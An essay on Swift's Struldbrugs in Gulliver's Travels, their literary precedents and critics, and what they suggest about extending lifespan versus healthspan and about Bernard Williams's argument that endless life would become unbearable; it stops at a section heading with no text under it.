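# Swift's Struldbrugs and Whether Endless Life Is Desirable

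## What are the Struldbrugs, and what does Swift's story say?

The Struldbrugs are an imaginary class of people in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a satirical novel by the Irish clergyman Jonathan Swift (1667–1745). They age like anyone else, but they cannot die and never stop ageing. Readers have long taken them as a warning against the wish to live for ever, and people still cite them in arguments about extending human life, above all by slowing or reversing ageing. How good a warning they are depends on what goes wrong for them, and Swift describes more than one problem.

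The novel parodies travel books. Its narrator, a ship's surgeon named Lemuel Gulliver, visits a nation of tiny people, a nation of giants, a flying island and a country of rational horses. Claude Rawson, in his introduction to *Gulliver's Travels* (2005), says Swift wrote the book in 1721–25 and wrote Part III last. It went on sale on 28 October 1726 as *Travels into Several Remote Nations of the World*, credited to Gulliver, without Swift's name. The Struldbrugs appear in chapter 10 of Part III, *A Voyage to Laputa, Balnibarbi, Luggnagg, Glubbdubdrib, and Japan*.

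The Struldbrugs live in Luggnagg, an island kingdom where Gulliver stays three months and which trades with Japan. Visitors to the king must crawl towards the throne licking the floor, and the king has it strewn with poison when he wants to kill a nobleman. Visitors must also recite a set compliment, which Swift translates as a wish that His Majesty may outlive the sun by "eleven Moons and an half". Gulliver therefore wishes the king an absurdly long life before he hears of anyone who actually has one.

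### Gulliver's plan and the correction

A gentleman of the country asks Gulliver whether he has seen any of their "Struldbruggs, or Immortals". Very rarely, the man explains, a child is born with a red circular spot over the left eyebrow, an infallible sign that it will never die. The spot starts out about the size of a silver threepence. It turns green at twelve, deep blue at twenty-five and coal black at forty-five, by which time it is as large as a shilling. These births happen by chance in any family, and a Struldbrug's own children are mortal. The gentleman puts the total at no more than 1,100 in the kingdom, about fifty of them in the capital, including a girl of three. He later mentions that only two or three are born in an age, but their number grows because none of them dies.

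Gulliver is overjoyed. He calls the Struldbrugs the happiest of people because they are free from the constant fear of death, and he wonders why the king has not filled his council with them. His hosts ask what he would do if he had been born one. He has often imagined this, as he has imagined being a king or a general. He would first get rich, and he expects that thrift would make him the wealthiest man in the kingdom in about two hundred years. He would outdo everyone in learning, record every public event and change of fashion, and become the "Oracle of the Nation". His real friends would be a dozen fellow immortals. He would also have a few mortals to dinner, but time would harden him to their deaths, until he minded them no more than a gardener minds the loss of last year's pinks and tulips. Together the immortals would warn mankind against each new corruption. He would also live to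 see the discovery of the longitude, perpetual motion and the universal medicine.

The company laughs, and the gentleman who has been interpreting corrects Gulliver. He has served as ambassador in Balnibarbi and Japan, where there are no Struldbrugs, and found that everybody there wants a long life and that even the oldest hope for one more day. In Luggnagg, where people see the Struldbrugs, they are less eager to live long. He says Gulliver's scheme assumed "a Perpetuity of Youth, Health, and Vigour", which nobody could be foolish enough to hope for. The question, he says, is how a man would spend an endless life "under all the usual Disadvantages which old Age brings along with it".

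The interpreter concedes that few people would admit to wanting immortality on such terms. But nearly everyone wants to put death off a while longer, however late it comes, and someone who always wants a little longer is gradually choosing the Struldbrug's life.

It is also odd that the interpreter, who has immortals for neighbours, dismisses perpetual youth as too fantastic to wish for. The eighteenth-century editor John Hawkesworth raised this objection, as J. Leeds Barroll notes in *Gulliver and the Struldbruggs* (1958). Hawkesworth answered that immortality is a plain fact to a Luggnaggian, while eternal youth does not exist in his world. That seems right as a defence of Swift's technique, but it also means that the interpreter rules out youth without arguing that a youthful immortal would be unhappy.

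### The life of a Struldbrug

Until about thirty, Struldbrugs behave like everyone else. By their own account, they then grow steadily more melancholy until eighty, which is as long as other people in Luggnagg live. By that age they have all the usual failings of the old and many more. They are "Opinionative, Peevish, Covetous, Morose, Vain, Talkative", incapable of friendship, and feel no affection for descendants beyond their grandchildren. Their ruling passions are envy and desires they can no longer satisfy. They envy the young their vices and the old their deaths, and at every funeral they lament that others have gone to "a Harbour of Rest" they can never reach. They remember only what they learned in youth and middle age, and that badly. The least miserable are those who become senile, because people pity and help them more, and because they lack many of the others' bad qualities.

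Struldbrugs' legal status also changes at eighty. A marriage between two Struldbrugs ends when the younger reaches that age, on the ground that people condemned to perpetual life through no fault of their own should not have "their Misery doubled by the Load of a Wife". Struldbrugs also become legally dead at eighty. Their heirs inherit at once, leaving them a small allowance, and the public supports those who are poor. They can no longer hold any post of trust or profit, buy land, take a lease or give evidence in court, even about land boundaries.

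At ninety they lose their teeth and hair. They can no longer distinguish tastes, and they eat whatever they can get, without appetite. Their diseases continue without getting better or worse. They forget the names of ordinary things and of their closest friends. They cannot read for pleasure, because they forget the start of a sentence before they reach the end. The language keeps changing, so Struldbrugs of one age cannot understand those of another. After two hundred years they can exchange only a few general words with their mortal neighbours, and so they live, as Gulliver puts it, "like Foreigners in their own Country".

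Gulliver meets five or six Struldbrugs. Although his friends introduce him as a great traveller, none of them asks him a question. They ask only for *slumskudask*, a "token of remembrance", which is a polite way to beg without breaking the law against it. The meeting leaves him ashamed of his plan, and he would rather die any death a tyrant could invent than live like that. The king teases him and suggests he take a couple home to England to arm his people against the fear of death. Gulliver would gladly have paid to transport them, but the law of Luggnagg forbids sending Struldbrugs abroad.

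In modern terms, Swift gives the Struldbrugs an endless lifespan but leaves their healthspan, the part of life spent in good health, about as long as an ordinary person's. Swift had no evidence about whether real gains in lifespan follow this pattern.

### Decay, dread and property

Swift makes three separate complaints about undying people in this chapter, and they do not stand or fall together.

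The complaint readers remember best is the Struldbrugs' decay. They lose their teeth, forget words, and cannot get to the end of a sentence. This complaint depends entirely on the interpreter's condition that immortals grow old, so it would not apply to immortals who didn't age.

The second is a complaint about endlessness. The interpreter says that, besides the ordinary infirmities of age, the Struldbrugs have many faults that come from "the dreadful Prospect of never dying" (the first edition has "Prospects"). Two details support this. Their melancholy sets in at thirty, decades before their bodies fail, and those who lose their minds, and presumably forget the prospect, are better off than those who don't. But a Struldbrug of thirty has seen older ones and knows what is coming, so the dread may be of endless old age rather than endless life. Swift never shows a Struldbrug who stays young,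 so we can't tell from the chapter which it is. The philosopher Bernard Williams later argued that even someone who never aged would have reason to fear living for ever.

The dread also depends on the Struldbrugs being unable to die. They have what is now called true immortality, meaning that nothing can kill them. A medically immortal person would be safe from ageing and disease, but could still die by accident, violence or suicide. If they came to hate life, they would not have to envy the dead at funerals. Medical immortality is the only kind that anyone working on ageing could conceivably deliver, so this part of Swift's warning applies to real life extension only in a weakened form, if at all.

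The complaint about property comes last, and Gulliver makes it in his own voice. He approves of the Luggnagg laws and thinks any country with Struldbrugs would need them. He reasons that avarice always comes with old age, so the immortals would in time own the whole nation and "engross the Civil Power", then ruin the public because they lacked the ability to use that power. Swift was convinced that owning land leads to governing, though the step may look abrupt to a modern reader. In *Thoughts on Various Subjects* (1727), he wrote that law in a free country is, or ought to be, the decision of the majority of those who own land. The idea goes back to the seventeenth-century political writer James Harrington, who held that power follows property. On that view, undying landowners would gain control of the government without having to seize it.

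Gulliver does not seem to notice that this is his own plan. He meant to spend two centuries becoming the richest man in the kingdom and then to advise everyone. He objects that immortals would accumulate wealth and be incompetent to manage it, but only the incompetence depends on their being decrepit. A vigorous Struldbrug would manage the estate far better and would still never pass it on. Modern writers on undying societies have taken up the question of how well the Luggnagg laws would work as a remedy.

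### Tithonus, Juvenal and the moralists

The idea of immortality without youth is older than Swift. The main precedent is the Greek myth of Tithonus, which the *Homeric Hymn to Aphrodite* tells. Eos, goddess of the dawn, falls in love with Tithonus, a Trojan prince, and asks Zeus to make him immortal. Zeus agrees, but she has forgotten to ask for youth as well. When Tithonus can no longer lift his limbs, she shuts him in a room, where his voice babbles on without end. In later versions he shrivels into a cicada.

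Like Gulliver, Eos wishes for endless life and takes youth for granted. But Tithonus suffers because her request was badly worded, and a better one would have saved him, whereas nobody asked for the Struldbrugs' condition and nobody can change it. Tithonus is also one man shut in a room, while Swift describes over a thousand Struldbrugs with heirs, pensions and a place in property law, details that have no counterpart in the myth.

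The tenth satire of the Roman poet Juvenal, on the foolish things people pray for, including a long life, is the closer match for the physical details. Juvenal's old man has toothless gums and a palate too dull to enjoy food or wine, and he forgets the names of his slaves and the face of the friend he dined with last night. Nearly all of this reappears in the Struldbrugs at ninety, but unlike them, Juvenal's old man eventually dies.

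The commentary on *Thoughts on Various Subjects* suggests that the remark about avarice also has an older source, Cicero, who thought nothing more absurd than gathering more provisions for the road as the road gets shorter. Swift watched for avarice in himself, and in 1729 he told the poet Alexander Pope that he could not yet accuse himself of it.

### What Swift was attacking

The earliest critics read the chapter as a lesson in accepting death. Orrery, in *Remarks on the Life and Writings of Dr. Jonathan Swift* (1752), thought that compared with the Struldbrugs' immortality, death looks like a friend rather than "the King of Terrors". Three years later Swift's relative Deane Swift praised the episode as a lecture to reconcile the old to leaving a wretched life. The chapter itself supports this reading, since the king jokes about sending a pair of Struldbrugs to England to arm people there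 against the fear of death.

Barroll gave that reading scholarly support by setting the episode beside a long tradition of moral writing on old age and the fear of death, including Erasmus, Montaigne and the sermons of Swift's time. He cites William Sherlock, whose popular *Practical Discourse Concerning Death* (1689) held that people sunk in "flesh and sense" have great reason to fear dying, because they will find nothing they care about in the next world. On this reading, Gulliver not only forgets about old age but also makes the deeper mistake of wanting earthly life to last for ever when a Christian should be looking forward to another one. Swift, a cathedral dean, expressed a similar view in a 1728 letter about Pope's ailing mother, writing that even at twenty-five he would wish to be her age, to be as sure as she was of "a better life". Barroll acknowledges, however, that the fear of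 death was not a stock target of satire, as avarice and ambition were.

The chapter also satirises a fashionable subject of Swift's day, long life, on which his patron, the diplomat Sir William Temple, had written an essay called *Of Health and Long Life*. Projectors, the promoters of grand schemes, were always promising things like the longitude, perpetual motion and the universal medicine, and Swift mocks these promoters throughout Part III. By putting all three on Gulliver's list, he presents the dream of living for ever as another scheme of that kind.

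Critics disagree most about how much of Swift himself is in the story. Orrery believed that he "tacitly dreaded" becoming a Struldbrug and then, in his last years, became one. Émile Pons, annotating a French edition of 1927, also connected the Struldbrugs with a fear of old age, an approach that Barroll called out of date. But a list of rules that Swift drew up for his own old age supports Pons. Swift was about thirty-one when he wrote it, going by the date of 1699 in Jim McLaverty's introduction to the *Resolutions*. The Jonathan Swift Archive's text, *Resolutions when I come to be old*, includes vows not to be "peevish, or morose, or suspicious" and not to be covetous. *Other than a Dirty Old Man*, a post on the blog Purple Motes, quotes other vows against talking too much, talking about himself and being "positive", that is, opinionated. Each of the six adjectives that Swift applied to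 the Struldbrugs a quarter of a century later has a counterpart in these vows.

That is strong evidence that the portrait drew on something Swift had long had in mind, but weaker evidence of private terror. Temple died in January 1699 at seventy, and the Purple Motes post suggests that the young Swift was looking at his patron when he made the list. The faults were also commonplaces, as the tradition Barroll describes shows. Swift claimed in a letter that he began to think of death at forty-seven, though Tamara Bates, in *The Grand Elixir* (1995), finds the worry in his writing well before that. The two readings are easier to combine than Barroll allowed, because a man can fear old age and still write about it in the language of sermons. The commentary of the Ehrenpreis Centre for Swift Studies takes roughly this line in a note on the aphorism that comes closest to summing up the chapter,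 "Every Man desires to live long; but no Man would be old." The note treats the episode as an early climax of Swift's thoughts about ageing and dying.

Robert Fitzgerald proposed a much narrower target for the satire. He read Luggnagg as France and the Struldbrugs as the French Academy, the official guardian of the French language, whose members are called "immortals". The gentleman's phrase "Struldbruggs, or Immortals" fits this well, and it is a good joke that the guardians of a language can no longer follow it. But the Academy elects its forty members, while Luggnagg has over a thousand Struldbrugs, who are born by chance. The allegory may well explain the name and the jibe about language, but it does little to explain the funerals, the dissolved marriages or the dread that begins at thirty.

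## Would living longer mean a longer decay?

People who cite the Struldbrugs against life extension usually have the decay in mind. They argue that medicine has become good at postponing death but not decline, so the years it adds come at the end, when life is worst. On this view, someone who hopes to live to 120 is hoping for an extra forty years of extreme old age. Few people dispute that this would be undesirable. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wants medicine to defeat ageing, agrees that added years of sickness are pointless. The dispute is over whether living longer has to mean a longer decline.

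Writers still use Swift's story to warn that a longer life may mean a longer decay. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Immortality*, last updated in 2023, cites Tithonus and the Struldbrugs as examples of how useless a very long life is without renewed youth. The same encyclopedia's *Swift, Jonathan*, updated in September 2026, credits Swift with foreseeing "the perils of increased longevity without improved healthcare". In *Struldbrugs*, a 2014 column for the bioethics newsletter BioEdge, Cook applied the story to ageing populations. He thought modern medicine might keep the growing number of very old people from becoming Struldbrugs, but still expected them to become more dependent.

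People have also long made this argument without Swift. In 1977 Gruenberg called the rise in chronic illness "The Failure of Success", because medicine had learned to keep chronically ill people alive and so there were more of them. LongeviQuest's *The Failure of Our Success* (2026) revives the phrase. The American Society on Aging's *The End of Aging as We Know It* says more bluntly that we have "only slightly slowed down aging but significantly prolonged dying". It presents this failure as a reason to treat ageing itself rather than settle for shorter lives.

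Researchers call it an expansion of morbidity when the period of ill health before death gets longer, and a compression of morbidity when it gets shorter. James Fries introduced the idea of compression in 1980, hoping that medicine was heading that way.

### Emanuel's case for stopping at 75

The best-known attack on that hope comes from Ezekiel Emanuel, an American oncologist and bioethicist who helped design the Affordable Care Act. In *Why I want to die at 75*, Emanuel (2014) notes that American life expectancy at birth rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 79. Early in the twentieth century, the gains came from saving children through vaccines, antibiotics and better care. Since 1960 they have come mainly from extending the lives of people over 60, so that "we are stretching out old age". He expects Americans to live longer than their parents but to be more incapacitated, and he thinks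 people who want to live for ever believe in compression because they badly want it to be true.

Emanuel chose 75 because he thinks both mind and body have declined markedly by then. In an interview for the Milken Institute's *quality life not quantity matters*, he pointed to slower thinking, less creativity, and trouble climbing stairs or walking a quarter of a mile. He doesn't plan to kill himself, and he opposes legalising euthanasia and assisted suicide, according to Live Science's *I Hope to Die at 75*. Instead, he plans to stop trying to prolong his life. MIT Technology Review's *A doctor and medical ethicist argues life after 75 is not worth* reported in 2019 that he would refuse even antibiotics and vaccinations after that age. He also asked whether old people contribute enough to justify what they consume. That worry is separate from decay, since a person can enjoy life without contributing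 much.

Emanuel has since made an exception. Eisenberg, in *Dr. Ezekiel Emanuel Says Ignore the "Wellness Industrial Complex"*, reports that Emanuel, now 68, would take a Covid vaccine after 75 to lower his risk of death, hospital treatment or complications. This seems to fit the view of Swift's interpreter that nearly everyone wants to put death off a little longer. But Gounder, in *The Inside Scoop on Longevity*, found that in 2026 Emanuel had not otherwise changed his mind and feared dementia more than death.

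Ringel, Ringel and Caplan (2025) reply in *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* that critics of longevity research assume a longer life would mean more years of sickness. Those who call the old a drain on society imagine a 120-year-old who has spent almost half of life ill and getting worse, although the research aims to extend the healthy years. Ringel and her co-authors ask readers to imagine instead a surgeon who can operate for another thirty years, or grandparents fit enough to look after small children. The complaint is fair, but neither imagined case is evidence of how healthy people would be if they lived longer.

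Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Emanuel describes what medicine has achieved so far, mostly by treating one disease at a time, while Ringel and colleagues describe what it might achieve by slowing ageing. To settle whether a longer life would mean a longer decay, we need to know whether a treatment can keep an old body alive for long without also keeping it in better condition.

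### Why frailty kills

The biologist David Gems, who studies ageing in worms, thinks medicine is very unlikely to produce a Tithonus. *The aging-disease false dichotomy* (Gems, 2015) argues that ageing in the harmful sense, which biologists call senescence, consists of diseases and malfunctions that become more common with age, rather than being a background process that accompanies them. Examples include heart disease, neurodegeneration and osteoporosis, and many of these conditions kill. A person with failing lungs and wasted muscles can die from a fall or a chest infection that a forty-year-old would get over. Someone who keeps getting frailer therefore becomes more likely to die each year.

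A rough calculation shows how unlikely a Struldbrug's long survival would be at human death rates. In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) use a standard mortality formula fitted to American life expectancy. The death rate at age *a* is 0.3319 × e^(0.0966(*a* − 97.6)), so it rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. At 105, the chance of dying within the year is about one half. If the risk then stopped rising, an assumption that favours the Struldbrug, the chance of living another fifty years would be 2^−50, or about one in 1.1 million billion. Even if all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had reached 105, the odds would be about ten thousand to one against any of them reaching 155.

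To have an even chance of living those fifty years, a 105-year-old would need a yearly risk of death of about 1.4 per cent throughout. The same formula gives that risk at about age 65. So a treatment that produced anything like a Struldbrug would have to give 105-year-olds the death rate of people forty years younger while leaving them as frail as before.

Gems knew of no researcher who had prolonged the decay of old age in a laboratory animal, at least not in a worm or a fruit fly. Some worms have lived up to ten times their usual adult lifespan. These worms live longer because their illnesses start later, and they then fall ill and die much as other worms do.

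This is good evidence against a decline like the Struldbrugs', but it doesn't settle Emanuel's worry. He fears several years of dementia rather than two centuries of it, and a small gap between survival and health would be enough to cause that. Laboratory worms also don't get dialysis, pacemakers or nursing care, which can keep people alive in a condition that would otherwise kill them.

Gems doubts that a single process causes all the diseases of ageing. If he is right, a drug might protect the heart without slowing the brain's decline. He accepts that treatments could add years of sickness, but based on animal studies he thinks it more likely that people would be sick for about as many years as now, which would be a smaller share of a longer life.

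More recent results do not settle how long the sick period would last. Ringel and colleagues report that epigenetic reprogramming, a technique that resets chemical markings on DNA, has more than doubled the remaining lifespan of aged mice, but this does not measure how long the mice were ill. There is less evidence for people. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging expectations and science*, concluded that nobody had yet proved any longevity treatment effective. In November 2026, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, noted that randomised trials in healthy people had still not shown any of the candidate drugs to extend lifespan or overall healthspan.

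### More sick years and more healthy ones

Population figures partly support Emanuel. In *Awareness, knowledge, and motivations about lifespan, healthspan, and Healthy Longevity Medicine*, Wang, Szücs and colleagues (2025) put the gap between healthspan and lifespan at about nine years worldwide and say it is growing. For the United States, Scott and colleagues use a life expectancy of 78.9 years and a healthy life expectancy of 68.5, a gap of 10.4 years.

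The gap can grow even when most of the added years are healthy. Scott and colleagues also find that the proportion of life spent in good health has stayed roughly constant. At the American proportion of about 87 per cent, ten more years of life would bring nearly nine more healthy years and a little over one more sick year, whereas a Struldbrug would be sick for all ten. The table compares these possibilities for an imaginary person who would have lived to 80, with the last ten years in poor health, but now lives to 100.

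| What happens to the sick period | Healthy years | Sick years | Sick share of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension: death at 80 | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| It gets shorter | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| It lasts as long as before, roughly as Gems expects | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| It keeps its share of life, roughly the record so far | 87.5 | 12.5 | 12.5% |
| It takes up every added year, as for a Struldbrug | 70 | 30 | 30% |

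People who argue about whether morbidity is expanding can easily talk past each other. If people are sick for the same share of a longer life, they spend more years sick, so Emanuel can fairly say that old age is being stretched out. But they also get 17.5 more healthy years, and most people would probably take that trade.

The gap can also sound worse than it is. Scott and colleagues weight each year by the person's health, so ten years at 90 per cent of full health add one year to the gap. The American gap of 10.4 years therefore includes many small losses of health throughout life as well as the large ones near the end. This won't reassure someone whose main fear is dementia, because an average can't predict how bad their own last years will be.

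A treatment aimed at ageing might also leave people with some years of illness. Scott and colleagues simulated the effects of metformin, a diabetes drug that some researchers hope will slow ageing, using data from a study of 41,204 men with diabetes. In the simulation, starting treatment at 75 raised life expectancy by 2.9 to 4.3 years, depending on the person's present age, but raised healthy life expectancy by only 1.7 to 2.5 years. Large trials still need to confirm these estimates, and the drug may do less for people without diabetes.

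### The price of a Struldbrug year

Scott and colleagues also tried to estimate how much decay reduces the value of a longer life, using scenarios named after fictional characters. In the "Struldbrugg" case, death rates rise more slowly with age but health declines as fast as it does now. In the "Dorian Gray" case, named after Oscar Wilde's character who keeps his looks until he dies, people live no longer but stay healthier. In the "Peter Pan" case, ageing itself slows, so people live longer and stay healthier.

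The prices come from the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to judge safety rules. It is based on what people will give up to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,150 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $11.5 million to prevent one death on average, the value the study uses for American adults between 25 and 65. The study then models a person who decides how much to work, spend and rest, knowing how long they are likely to live and in what health. For each future year, it multiplies the person's health by their enjoyment of consumption and leisure and by their chance of being alive, discounts the result for delay, and adds it to a total. The price of a treatment is what the person would pay for the resulting increase in that total.

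Valued at birth, the first extra year of life in the Struldbrugg case is worth $118,100 if more people survive to roughly the ages at which the oldest die now, and $96,500 if those ages rise. The first extra year of healthy life expectancy is worth up to $242,000, and the first extra year of life from slower ageing is worth $178,700. Only raising the age of death can add as many as thirty years. The thirtieth is worth $35,000 in the Struldbrugg case and $91,100 with slower ageing. Both values fall partly because the gains lie further in the future, but the Struldbrugg value also falls because the added years are spent in worse and worse health.

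The model gives these years a positive value because of how it treats illness. It multiplies the enjoyment of life by a health factor that can get very small but always stays above zero. As long as a person's consumption and leisure stay above the level at which life is just worth living, another year always adds something, however ill they are. The positive value is therefore largely an assumption about frail life, and someone who thinks a year of severe dementia is worse than no year at all would reject it.

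Swift's Struldbrugs would reject it too, since they envy the dead at every funeral. But people in the model keep their savings, whereas Struldbrugs lose their estates at eighty. People in the model also expect to die, even those who live longest, so it doesn't include any dread of an endless future. It measures how much people might pay for some extra years of ordinary decline, a more realistic prospect than Swift's but a much milder one.

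One of its results does fit what Swift's interpreter observed abroad, that even the oldest people hope for one more day. An 80-year-old would pay $288,100 for a first Struldbrugg year gained by pushing back the age of death, about three times the price at birth. This result doesn't depend on a special fear of death, because an 80-year-old has already survived long enough to use the extra year and will get it soon.

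### How long people say they want to live

Surveys have asked the public something like the interpreter's question. Donner and colleagues, in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), surveyed 1,000 Americans. With physical and mental health guaranteed, 79.7 per cent wanted to live past 120, and 53.1 per cent chose to live indefinitely. Yu and colleagues report that without the guarantee, 65.3 per cent preferred to live only to 85. But Wang and colleagues describe that second question as being about keeping "mental or physical youthfulness", so it may have offered part of the guarantee.

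The answers were also limited to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. Anyone who wanted to reach 95 had to choose between 85 and 120, and anyone who wanted less than 85 had no way to say so. Still, the large contrast between the two questions suggests that many Americans who don't want a very long life are objecting to the decay.

Results differ in other countries. Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, surveyed 249 Swiss adults in spring 2025. Only 25.7 per cent agreed that they would live indefinitely in good health if they could, and 23.7 per cent wanted another 100 youthful years. Respondents ticked statements from a list in a survey about freezing the dead for later revival, and the researchers work for organisations that promote the practice. It is also a little strange that fewer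 people chose the 100 years, since anyone who would live in good health for ever should presumably want the next hundred years of it. Some people probably ticked the statements that appealed to them most and skipped others they would have accepted.

The Singapore survey by Rosenthal and colleagues is larger and harder to explain away. In 2024, interviewers went door to door and asked adults how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health for ever. Of the 2,003 who answered the questions used in the analysis, about 65 per cent chose an age between 60 and 90, and only about 8 per cent wanted more than 120 years. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture accounts for much of the difference from the American result, and cite earlier research in which people in Hong Kong and Taiwan tended to want shorter lives than Americans and Germans.

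How long people wanted to live also had no clear relation to whether they would take drugs to improve their health. About a third were willing, and their willingness depended most on whether they thought the drugs would work. Similarly, Gems has noticed that people may call it selfish to want a longer life, but nobody says that about wanting to stay free of cancer. If treatments lengthen life mainly by preventing disease, a person who wants only to avoid illness may live longer anyway.

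Some of the Singapore respondents may not have believed the promise of lasting health, or may have thought it greedy to ask for more than a normal lifespan. But if they took the question as written, most of them turned down a longer life without decay, so fear of infirmities like the Struldbrugs' can't have been their only reason.

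## Would endless life be good for someone who stayed young?

Swift's interpreter never considered whether a Struldbrug who stayed young would be happy. The British philosopher Bernard Williams addressed almost the same question in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". He argued that endless life would eventually become unbearable even for someone who never aged, and that we are "lucky in having the chance to die".

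The essay takes its title from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, has been 42 for 300 years because her father, a court physician, tried out an elixir on her. Pereira and Timmerman (2020) note in *The (un)desirability of immortality* that she is 37 in some versions of the play. Her body has not aged, but she has become bored, cold and indifferent, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses another dose and dies. Williams treats ageing as a misfortune that comes with long life as we know it but needn't come with every long life. He asks whether anything would still be wrong with endless life if people didn't age.

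### How Elina ran out of reasons to live

Williams thought death was usually an evil, because it stops people getting what they want. But this is true only of some desires. Others are conditional on being alive, so a person can want food whenever she is hungry without wanting to live in order to eat. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, which is no reason to reach ninety. Williams called a desire categorical if it gives a person a reason to stay alive, as the desire to finish a novel or see her children grow up might. Someone who considers suicide and decides against it must have at least one categorical desire, because that desire settles whether she will have a future.

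He then set two conditions for reasonably wanting to live for ever. The person who lives for ever must really be the one who now wants to, and the life ahead must answer to the aims that make her want to survive. He thought no endless life could meet the second condition and stay bearable, whichever way her character went:

- If her character stays the same, so does the range of things she can care about. Given enough time, she will satisfy each of her categorical desires or lose interest in it, and then she will be bored with no way out.
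- If her character keeps changing, new desires can replace the old ones and she need not be bored. But in several thousand years she will care about nothing that she cares about now, so her present desires give her no reason to look forward to that life.

The condition about aims matters most here. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, note that Williams took bodily continuity to be enough for someone to remain the same person. On that view, a woman who changed completely over 5,000 years would still be the same woman, but at the start she would have had no reason to want to reach that future.

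Williams also demanded that an endless life contain something that makes boredom "unthinkable", not merely avoidable. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer calls this a double standard, since mortals are often bored and their lives are still worth living. Gorman replies that Williams meant a different kind of boredom from the kind that passes, as when people get sick of a television show after four episodes or spend a day unable to think of anything to do. Elina's boredom is permanent because she is right that nothing is left that could interest her. On this reading, Williams would accept an immortal often being bored, but he wants a guarantee that she will never end up like Elina.

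Asking for a guarantee is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose immortals had a 1 per cent chance in each century of becoming permanently bored. After 10,000 years, about 37 per cent of them would still be interested in life. After 100,000 years, about one in 23,000 would be. With any constant risk, however small, almost everyone would eventually become permanently bored. An immortal would have a real chance of avoiding this for ever only if the risk kept shrinking fast enough.

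Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, defends Williams along similar lines. He grants the critics that we may never run out of things to live for, but he thinks Williams needs to claim only that we might, and that death would then come too late. This claim is easier to accept but proves less. Mortals already risk dying too early, and Hauskeller's point doesn't establish which risk is worse.

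Thaddeus Metz doubts that boredom would be so bad. If Mother Teresa had been bored by every minute of her work with the sick, he says, her life would still have been meaningful. That seems right, but if she carried on because she wanted to help them, she still had a categorical desire, which Elina lacked.

### Would everyone run out of interests?

Most critics attack the claim that categorical desires run out. Fischer distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that repeat. Someone who has climbed Everest may not want to do it again, but people keep enjoying a favourite song or New Year fireworks if they leave enough time in between. Shelly Kagan thinks spacing them out would not help for ever. An immortal who had seen billions of great paintings would still have others left to see, but they would not be "new in a way that can still engage you afresh".

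Pereira and Timmerman reply that Kagan's argument requires a point after which one more painting adds nothing, and they see no principled way to locate it. A pleasure can keep shrinking without reaching zero. They also cite Fischer and his co-author Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, who find it absurd that after a certain number of close friendships another one would be worth nothing. Both points are good, but Williams's argument may not require the value to reach zero. A categorical desire has to be strong enough to make staying alive worth the trouble, and a faint wish to hear a song again might not be.

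Gorman thinks pleasure is the wrong measure, because even people who are enjoying themselves get bored when nothing interests them. J. Jeremy Wisnewski had imagined a musician who masters every instrument and then invents new ones for ever. Gorman doubts that minor variations, such as a trumpet with a slightly longer bell, would hold her attention. An endless project must keep offering interesting differences, and Gorman thinks some would, such as trying to paint one's best picture yet, a desire that can return after each success, or doing one good deed a day, which changes as the world does. Tanyi and Karlander think Williams overlooked curiosity, which they regard as a basic feature of human existence. Fischer, revisiting his 1994 article *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*, agrees with Kieran Setiya that activities aimed at a goal can lose their appeal once a person reaches it, while some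 activities without an end point can stay compelling indefinitely.

Gulliver's plan for his own immortality included both projects he could finish and projects he couldn't. He could have become rich, but he could never have completed his record of public events, because there would always be more of them.

These examples undermine the claim that everyone must end up like Elina. Williams's choice of example is also odd, because Elina gives up at 342, which is no closer to eternity than 42. In a commentary for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technologies, Danaher describes Samuel Scheffler's objection that Elina's story, if it shows anything, counts against any very long life. That makes the story more relevant to life extension, but also harder to believe. In *Who Wants to Live Forever?*, a 2026 article in the magazine Philosophy Now, Pollen suggests that on Fischer's view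 a reasonably imaginative person could fill three centuries comfortably.

Pollen also suggests that future people might engineer boredom away. Whether this would answer Williams depends on how it was done. Williams described Elina's boredom as almost a perception of how little her surroundings now offered her. A treatment that made her curious again would give her reasons to live, but if it only stopped her feeling bored, she would still have no reasons to live and be unable to notice that.

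### Forgetting as a cure for boredom

Christopher Belshaw's solution to boredom relies on ordinary forgetting rather than technology. He points out that a man at his twentieth *Hamlet* is bored partly because he remembers the other nineteen. Human memory is limited, so an immortal with an ordinary brain would gradually forget old pleasures and could enjoy them again. Gorman gives the example of learning the piano again after a break of a thousand years.

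Roy Perrett finds the idea of such a life "nauseating". He argues that someone who keeps forgetting her progress is pursuing goals that she either can never reach or has already reached infinitely many times. The second is impossible for anyone who was born, because at every age she has lived for only a finite time, but she would still have to suspect that she had done it all before. David Blumenfeld's work raises a similar concern, that such a life would contain nothing importantly new even if it always felt new. Gorman thinks people would react differently. An astute immortal would work out that she had probably tired of the piano several times already. This might spoil it for her, while someone else might happily play.

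The Struldbrugs who lose their memories are also the least miserable, but forgetting relieves their envy and perhaps their dread, not boredom. It also goes much too far for Belshaw's purposes. To enjoy *Hamlet* afresh, a person has to forget it over centuries and still be able to follow it for an evening, and an old Struldbrug can't even follow a sentence. Even milder forgetting would have ruined Gulliver's plan to outdo everyone in learning, so it suits people who want to repeat their pleasures much better than people who want to build something up.

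### Caring about a changed self

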